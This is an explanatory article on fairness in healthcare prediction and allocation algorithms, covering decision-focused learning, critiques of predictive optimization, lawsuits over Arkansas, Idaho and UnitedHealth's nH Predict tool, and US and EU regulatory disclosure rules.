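Wang and Chen then train the model for use with the chosen rule, an approach called decision-focused learning. During training, the computer divides the care using the model's predictions and compares the result with the best division possible given the true benefits. The shortfall is called regret. Their method adjusts the model to reduce regret, prediction error and the difference in prediction error between groups at the same time.

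They tested it on the synthetic patient records released by Obermeyer's team, with α set to 2. Compared with ordinary training, the best decision-focused method reduced regret by 33% with a simple linear model but by only 7% with a larger neural network, which already predicted well and so left less to correct. With the neural network, the method's advantage disappeared at lower values of α. Training on regret alone also left large differences in prediction error between Black patients and others, and with the linear model it produced more regret than ordinary training did.

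The experiment doesn't show that any patient would be better off. The records don't measure how much a nurse would help, so Wang and Chen constructed each patient's benefit, half from the number of chronic conditions and half from avoidable costs. If Black patients' avoidable costs are low partly because they get less care, the "true" benefits are biased. The rule could give patients any amount of care, which suits resources that are easy to divide, such as nursing hours, better than livers. Wang and Chen also designed a version of the rule that accounts for groups, but when α is 2, as in the main results, it gives the same allocation as the ordinary version, which balances individual patients without using their race.

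### The case against ranking by prediction

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) doubt that institutions should rank people this way at all. "Predictive optimization" is their term for using machine learning to predict an individual's future and basing a decision about that person on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and chose eight important systems to study, including Impact Pro, the commercial cost score.

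The researchers looked for seven flaws in each system. Good predictions may not lead to good decisions, the label may not match the goal, and the training data may not resemble the people the system scores. Many social outcomes are hard for anyone to predict. Technical fixes may not correct unequal performance between groups, people may have no real way to challenge a decision, and some may change their behaviour to get a better score. The researchers found at least partial evidence of every flaw in every system, though in Impact Pro the evidence for five of them was only partial or circumstantial.

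"Against Predictive Optimization" concludes that systems that make decisions about people by predicting their futures are illegitimate unless their developers can show otherwise, and it provides 27 questions for developers to answer. At present, critics usually have to prove that a system does harm. The paper's example of a sepsis model sold by Epic suggests why that is risky. Epic advertised an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model. An independent study later found an AUC of 0.63, and Epic stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version.

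Wang and colleagues' most important objection is that predicting an outcome is different from changing it. A forecast of rain is enough to decide whether to carry an umbrella, because the umbrella won't affect the weather. But a nurse is supposed to affect the patient's risk, so a forecast of that risk isn't enough to decide which patients should get a nurse. Wang and colleagues found no real system that resembled the umbrella case. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) similarly argues that these systems should be designed and evaluated as interventions.

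A hospital with 100 places and 1,000 candidates still has to choose somehow if it withdraws the score. Nurses or doctors may go back to choosing, and they make mistakes too. In the emergency visits described earlier, staff misjudged about a third of the most urgent cases. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is inconsistent, costly and biased, and that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harms.

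Official rules deserve the same scrutiny. The Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center's *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual* describes Johnson and Zhang's research on American housing vouchers and school funding, which officials allocate by sorting people or schools into categories and choosing by hand which categories come first. Johnson and Zhang's later survey about schools, *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness* (2025), found that parents rated algorithms as fairer than traditional ways of allocating resources. This is a reason not to assume that the public would welcome the removal of algorithms, though it doesn't show that the algorithms were fairer.

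The need to choose patients somehow is a good argument against banning every score, but developers still bear the burden of proof. A developer who believes that a score is better than a nurse's judgement can test this by using each to select patients from the same list, then comparing how ill the two groups are.

### Lotteries and simple categories

Wang and colleagues suggest partial lotteries for some scarce resources, in which everyone who meets a minimum standard enters a draw. Suppose 300 patients qualify for 100 places with a nurse. If the predictions were right, ranking the patients by predicted benefit would prevent 20 hospital admissions, while a draw would prevent 15. But if the score doesn't predict which of the 300 would benefit more, a draw would prevent as many admissions as the ranking, on average.

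A lottery also gives a programme the random comparison it needs to measure how much its nurses help. But a lottery can't correct a biased entry standard, such as the $6,000 cost threshold in the imaginary health plan described earlier.

The other option is to rank broad categories of people. When Covid-19 vaccines were scarce, American states gave priority to groups such as health workers, older people and those with weak immune systems, rather than ranking everyone by predicted risk of death. Wang and colleagues think this worked better in several ways. Health workers went early partly because they had put themselves in danger for others, which predicted risk of death would not reflect. People could also understand the order, argue about it and estimate when their turn would come, and officials could decide on the later groups while the first were being vaccinated.

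Categories have faults too. Officials rarely test whether categories achieve their purpose, well-organised groups can lobby for a higher place, and the categories themselves can be biased. For example, an American guideline recommends yearly lung scans for people aged 50 to 80 who have smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for 20 years and who still smoke or quit within the past 15 years. Coots and colleagues cite studies in which this rule missed Black people with lung cancer more often than White people with the disease. The 2% risk threshold missed Black people with lung cancer less often than any other group. The comparisons used different data, but they suggest that the same smoking history can mean a higher risk for a Black person.

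A programme can combine the two approaches by using predictions to define a few broad categories. For lung scans, it could set different smoking requirements at different ages so that people who just qualify have similar risks. The rule would still be short enough to print on a poster, and researchers could check it against actual cancer cases.

### Whether remedies have changed anyone's care

Most of the evidence on remedies concerns how models perform on past data. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies published up to November 2022. About 85% of the results it collected showed less bias, but all 35 studies used existing data, and none tested a remedy in clinical use.

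The studies measured success by comparing groups on measures like error rates and calibration. Those measures usually depend on the recorded label, so a study could report less bias while the true gap grew, as in the census experiment. Only three of the 35 studies changed the outcome that the model predicted, including Obermeyer and colleagues' study of the cost score and Pierson and colleagues' work on knee pain.

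Tseng, Holbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, graded 16 studies by how close they had come to clinical use. Eleven offered only preliminary technical evidence, five had some clinical validation, and none had reached clinical implementation. One of the stronger studies recalibrated two risk scores for subgroups among more than a million people, but it did not test whether this changed anyone's treatment. Some of the 16 were not about fairness to patients, including one in which the "minority" was a set of 12 faulty radiotherapy plans.

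A broader review by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health*, identified 17 studies of how 18 algorithms affected these disparities. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Impact of healthcare algorithms on racial and ethnic disparities in health* (2023), algorithms could perpetuate or worsen disparities and sometimes reduced them. They reduced disparities when developers deliberately used race to address a known gap, for example in kidney allocation.

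The review also looked at remedies, and Medical Xpress (2024) reports that its 63 studies revealed no single solution. HCN's *Algorithms at the Intersection of Technology and Equity in Healthcare* lists 51 modelling studies and only one randomised trial among them, so the review provides much more evidence about what remedies might do than about what they have done for patients.

A hospital can collect better evidence by introducing a remedy in different clinics on randomly chosen dates. It could then compare who was offered care, who received it and how their health changed. Even without random dates, researchers could link restored kidney waiting time to a rise in transplants for Black patients, because they had national records from before and after the change. The liver scheme also has national records, but two and a half years after its 2022 update, patient groups were still asking whether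 the update had helped people with cancer.

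## What courts and regulators can demand

A hospital can start auditing a score with its own records, but a patient or an outside auditor needs a law that makes somebody hand over the label, the data or the allocation rule. In the United States, outsiders learned much of what they know about disputed formulas because people who lost care sued. These people mostly sued over unfair procedures or broken contracts, not discrimination, which affected what they got to see.

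### Home-care formulas in Arkansas and Idaho

Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, used to get 56 hours of help a week through Arkansas's Medicaid programme. In 2016 the state reassessed her and cut this to 32 hours, although her condition had not improved. Colin Lecher's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (2018), published by The Verge, reports that nurses had previously used a questionnaire as a guide and decided the hours themselves. Under the new system, software used about 60 of the answers to sort each person into a group, which determined their hours. A few different answers could reduce someone's help by dozens of hours a month.

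Some of the cuts were wrong even by the formula's standards. The software vendor had used a version that ignored problems related to diabetes. Cerebral palsy was also miscoded, so hundreds of people got the wrong number of hours, usually too few. The questionnaire caused other errors, such as when an assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems.

Legal Aid of Arkansas challenged the system in federal and state court. In 2016, a federal judge found that the state's letters did not properly explain the cuts to the people affected. In the state case, *Ledgerwood*, the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the formula in 2017. In 2018, the trial judge barred the state from using it because officials had not given the public proper notice of the change and a chance to comment. The state later adopted a different method. The courts required an explanation for each recipient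 and public notice of the rule, but did not decide how many hours anyone needed.

Idaho cut the budgets of adults with developmental disabilities, some by 20% or 30%. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho asked how the state had calculated the new figures, officials called the formula a trade secret, but a federal court made them disclose it. According to the ACLU's *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted in Idaho ACLU Case* (2017), the state had built the formula from past records but had thrown out about two-thirds of them because of errors and missing information, which left a small and uneven sample.

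In 2016 the court ruled in *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the formula set budgets arbitrarily and violated the constitutional right to due process. The state agreed in a settlement to replace the formula. This ruling went further than the Arkansas rulings because the court examined whether the formula was reliable as well as whether the state had explained it.

Due process helped these patients because Medicaid is a public benefit, and the government can't take it away without giving the person a fair chance to object. A private insurer usually has no such constitutional duty, so its customers need another legal argument, and their choice of argument limits which documents they can demand.

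### The nH Predict lawsuit

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). His family paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. In November 2023 his estate became the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group, its insurance arm and naviHealth, the subsidiary that developed the forecasting tool nH Predict. The plaintiffs had Medicare Advantage plans, which private companies offer as an alternative to traditional Medicare.

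The plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) says that nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients to estimate how long the patient will need care and when they should leave. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) lists other outputs, including how much function the patient may regain, how much help they will need at home and their risk of returning to hospital.

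The exact label matters here as much as it did for the commercial cost score. Some past patients will have left a nursing home because they had recovered, and others because their insurer stopped paying. If naviHealth trained the tool on how long past patients stayed, its predictions would reflect how much care those patients received, which may be less than they needed.

The plaintiffs allege that the company used these forecasts in place of doctors' judgement. They say that managers told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted number of days (about four hours for a 17-day stay), and disciplined or fired people who departed from the forecasts. The plaintiffs also allege that staff refused to give patients and doctors the tool's reports because the information was proprietary.

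UnitedHealth denies this. It says that only physicians refuse coverage, that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient, and that they do not rely on nH Predict. Care coordinators, who are mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but not deny it. They use the forecasts to plan for a patient's discharge and to help decide when to review whether the patient still qualifies.

Even on the company's account, the forecast could affect who loses coverage. Suppose the tool predicts 14 days for one patient and 24 for another with the same needs, and their coordinators schedule reviews for days 12 and 22. The first patient could lose coverage ten days sooner, even if the doctor who decides never sees the forecast. An auditor would therefore need the review dates as well as the reasons for each denial.

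In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five of the plaintiffs' seven state-law claims because federal Medicare law overrides most state rules for these plans. The two surviving claims are breach of contract and breach of the contract's implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealthcare had stated in its plan documents that its clinical staff and physicians make decisions about care, so the case is now about whether they did. The plaintiffs could win or lose regardless of how accurate nH Predict's forecasts were.

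### What UnitedHealth had to hand over

That narrow question shaped the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on 9 March. Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. The court ordered UnitedHealth to disclose documents about how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. The company also had to name the tool's developers and the members of its internal AI Review Board, and hand over the board's reviews of the tool.

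The court also ordered UnitedHealth to produce some evidence about incentives, including the savings it expected on this kind of care when it bought naviHealth, and the performance reviews, pay and discipline of staff who made recommendations about patients' care. UnitedHealth also had to provide documents about government investigations into its use of AI for these claims. The court cited a 2024 Senate report as finding that the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This doesn't show how much of the increase came from the forecasts, because naviHealth also took over reviewing claims.

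UnitedHealth did not have to disclose the tool's data, rules, source code or underlying medical guidelines, because the court was not persuaded that they were relevant to a contract claim. The documents it did have to disclose may show the label and the aims behind it, but without the data, the plaintiffs' experts can't check whether equally ill patients from different groups get similar forecasts. A discrimination claim would have given the plaintiffs a stronger reason to ask for the data. Material disclosed in discovery also goes to the other side's lawyers, so the public may never see much of it.

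The company originally had 21 days to comply. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports that the company blamed the delay on the volume of data and the difficulty of collecting records going back nearly nine years. In May the court granted another short extension.

In the latest dispute, *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026) argues that members overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the review by clinicians that they had been promised. UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which can block claims for damages that challenge a price filed with a regulator. On 1 September 2026 the court allowed this and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to submit their expert evidence.

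*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask to represent all affected members and called for the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. A scheduling order of 18 September, the most recent filing listed in Georgetown Law's litigation tracker, may have pushed these dates back. The court has not yet ruled on whether nH Predict replaced doctors' decisions.

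### What the 90% figure measures

The complaint says that nH Predict has a "90% error rate", a figure often repeated in news reports and social media posts. The plaintiffs base it on their claim that over 90% of denials are reversed through internal appeals or by federal administrative judges. They make this claim "upon information and belief", which means they think it is true but do not claim direct knowledge. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the allegation and says the figure appears to describe Medicare Advantage plans in general, including those of other companies.

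Even if the figure is right for UnitedHealth, it describes only the denials that patients appealed. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, patients appeal 100 of them, and 90 of those appeals succeed. If 180 of the other 900 denials were also wrong, then 270 of the 1,000 denials, or 27%, were wrong. Patients with a strong case are probably more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate may overstate the share of denials that were wrong. But some of the sickest patients may be unable to appeal, so unchallenged denials weren't necessarily right.

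Let a be the share of denials that patients appeal and r the share of those appeals that succeed. If every reversal means that the denial was wrong, then

a × r ≤ share of denials that were wrong ≤ a × r + (1 − a)

According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. With a reversal rate of 90%, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18%, if every unchallenged denial was right, to 99.98%, if every one was wrong. The appeal and reversal rates are therefore almost no help in estimating how many denials were wrong overall.

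The 0.2% figure is also doubtful because the complaint takes it from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, not Medicare Advantage. Potter gives more relevant figures for Medicare Advantage in 2023. Insurers made nearly 50 million decisions on requests for advance approval and denied 3.2 million. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. If the rates were exactly 12% and 80%, between 9.6% and 97.6% of denials were wrong, depending on how many of the unappealed denials were wrong. That is between 0.6% and 6.2% of all decisions, not counting wrongly approved requests. These figures cover every insurer and many kinds of care, so they are not an estimate for nH Predict either.

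A reversal may not mean the denial was wrong when it was made. The patient may have supplied new records or become sicker since. The plaintiffs themselves accuse UnitedHealth of paying claims that reach the last stages of appeal to keep anyone from completing the process. If that is true, some reversals reflect legal tactics and are weak evidence of what the patient needed.

None of these rates measures the forecast's error, which is the difference between the days nH Predict estimated and the days the patient needed. To measure that, independent clinicians would have to review a random sample of patients, including people whose care the insurer approved and people who never appealed. The high reversal rate is still a good reason to investigate. An insurer that loses most appeals should have to show that the denials nobody appealed were sound.

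### Bias against a group, or hidden error?

None of these three cases has shown the kind of bias against a social group that researchers found in the commercial cost score. The Arkansas and Idaho rulings were about fair procedure and reliability. None of the seven claims against UnitedHealth alleged discrimination, and the evidence described so far doesn't compare its patients by race, sex or income.

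Arkansas comes closest, because its coding error mostly reduced hours of care for people with one disability. If they received fewer hours than people with equal needs and a different diagnosis, the error systematically disadvantaged a group. But the courts did not make that comparison, and correcting the code would have removed the error without showing whether the formula was fair to everyone else.

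Any of the three systems could still be socially biased. A group that had less care in the past could get shorter forecasts from nH Predict or smaller budgets from a formula like Idaho's. Appeals could add to the disadvantage if people with money, education or relatives nearby are more likely to challenge a denial. The cases show that patients can expose serious errors without proving discrimination, and may win without anyone checking for it.

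### What each set of rules requires

Regulators can demand information before anyone sues. For a risk score, the two most useful things to demand are the exact label and the results for each group, but few rules require both.

| Rules | Must someone disclose the label? | Must someone test by group? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1557 rule on patient care decision tools | No | No specific test, but "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of discrimination |
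| Federal rule on decision support in health records | Partly, as a description of the output | Yes, for tools the software developer supplies, until the repeal takes effect |
| California's law on insurers' use of AI | No | No specific test, although the law bans discrimination |
| Colorado's insurance law of 2021 | Not to the public | Yes, under rules the regulator sets for each type of insurance |
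| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Yes, in documents for the authorities | Yes, but the duties have not yet started |

### Section 1557 and disparate impact

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The ban covers most hospitals, state Medicaid agencies and Medicare Advantage insurers. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule that applies it to "patient care decision support tools". These tools need not be automated, so the rule can cover a paper flowchart or a point score as well as machine learning.

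Since 1 May 2025, the rule has also required organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of the protected traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. Unlike the transplant network's ban on race-based kidney estimates, the rule does not prohibit a particular formula. What counts as reasonable depends partly on what the developer has told the organisation and on the organisation's size, so a small clinic doesn't have to do as much as a large hospital chain.

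A weakness of the duty to search for tools is that it starts from their inputs. The commercial cost score did not use race, but it used age and sex, so a hospital would have to include it in the search. A hospital that checked only how the score used age and sex could easily miss the racial bias in its label. The general ban on discrimination still applies to such a score, but the rule does not require the hospital to compare how ill patients from different groups are at the same score, or to publish anything.

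Enforcing the ban has also become harder. The cost score is an example of disparate impact, in which a practice disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification, whether or not anyone intended the harm. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own regulations under Title VI, the civil rights law on race in federally funded programmes.

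An executive order can't repeal Section 1557, but it matters because patients have few ways to bring disparate-impact cases themselves. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that private individuals cannot sue to enforce Title VI's disparate-impact regulations. Courts have disagreed about whether Section 1557 gives them broader rights to sue. A patient who finds a gap like the one in the cost score may therefore have strong statistical evidence but nobody willing or able to enforce the law.

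### Disclosure in health-record software

The federal rule on health records instead required certified software to show 31 facts about each predictive tool that the software's developer supplied. These included the tool's output and intended use, whether it used race or other demographic inputs, how well its training data represented patients, and measures of its validity and fairness on test data.

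This was closer to what an auditor needs, but a company could still describe its tool's output vaguely, such as by writing that it predicts "risk" without explaining how it defined the outcome. Software could also mark certain facts as unavailable, including results from outside tests. Hospital staff could see the information, but patients had no right to it.

The government proposed removing these requirements in December 2025, as part of a wider effort to reduce regulation of health software. The government finalised the repeal in October 2026, Nonalgorithmic reported. Buyers may lose information on performance by subgroup, which most of the Epic documents in the earlier review left out when companies could choose what to disclose. A hospital can still require the same disclosures in its purchase contract, though a small hospital may have little bargaining power.

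Medicare Advantage insurers have separate rules. In February 2024 the federal agency that runs Medicare told them they could use software to predict how long a patient would need care, but could not end coverage based on that prediction alone. This addresses the central complaint about nH Predict without requiring insurers to disclose the label. A 2024 rule also required insurers to compare their use of advance approval between members who had low incomes or disabilities and members who did not. It was one of the few federal requirements for a comparison by group, but it covered only insurers' decisions and did not measure members' need for care. In late 2025 the agency proposed to abolish it.

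### State laws

Since January 2025, California has required that a licensed clinician make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. An insurer may use AI to help review requests, but the tool must use the patient's own medical history and can't rely only on data about groups. The law also bans discrimination and lets state regulators inspect the tool. It does not specify how insurers should compare groups, and it does not give patients access to the model.

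A 2025 Texas law also bars insurers from using automated systems to deny care. But the state's broader AI law, in force since January 2026, targets intentional discrimination, and under it disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent. New Jersey, by contrast, adopted civil rights rules in December 2025 that cover disparate impact, including from automated tools.

Colorado's 2021 insurance law comes closest to requiring an audit. It bars insurers from using outside consumer data, or algorithms that rely on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate, and lets the state require insurers to test for such discrimination. The test results go mainly to the regulator, which began with life insurance and extended its governance rules to health insurance in October 2025. Colorado also passed a much broader AI law in 2024, but legislators have repeatedly reconsidered it, so anyone relying on it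 will need to check which version is in force.

State laws may not help people like Lokken. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota explained that federal standards for Medicare Advantage plans override state law, except for rules on licensing and insurers' solvency. A Californian with a state-regulated plan could therefore have protections that a neighbour with a Medicare Advantage plan lacks, even if both insurers use the same software.

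### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that public authorities, or organisations acting for them, use to decide whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, including health care, or to reduce or withdraw that help. A system that learned from data to set home-care hours could therefore qualify. High-risk systems also include those used for pricing and risk assessment in health insurance, and for the triage of emergency patients. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the device needs an independent assessment before sale.

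A private hospital's score for choosing which patients get a nurse might not fit any of these categories, unless it counts as a medical device. The Act also does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, so it may not cover a fixed point score such as SOFA.

For systems that do qualify, the Act requires much of the information needed for the earlier checks. Developers must record what they designed the system to optimise and what they assume their data "are supposed to measure and represent", which comes close to describing the measurement model behind the label. They must also examine their data for bias and document how accurate the system is for the groups it is meant to serve.

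Most of this information goes to regulators and the organisations that use the system. Patients get less, though the Act gives people a right to an explanation when certain high-risk systems contribute to a decision that significantly affects them. Before first using a system, public bodies must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights.

These duties are not yet in force. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as public benefits, insurance and triage, and in August 2027 for medical devices. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the first group to 2 December 2027 and medical devices to 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

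Until then, patients in the EU can use data protection law, which gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind certain fully automated decisions. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In 2025 it added that the person must get an understandable explanation of how the system used their data, and that a company claiming a trade secret must let a court or regulator decide what to disclose. Both cases were about credit, but a patient could make the same argument about a medical score that largely determines who gets care. She would learn how the system used her data, but she would still need information about other patients to find out whether it treats her group fairly.
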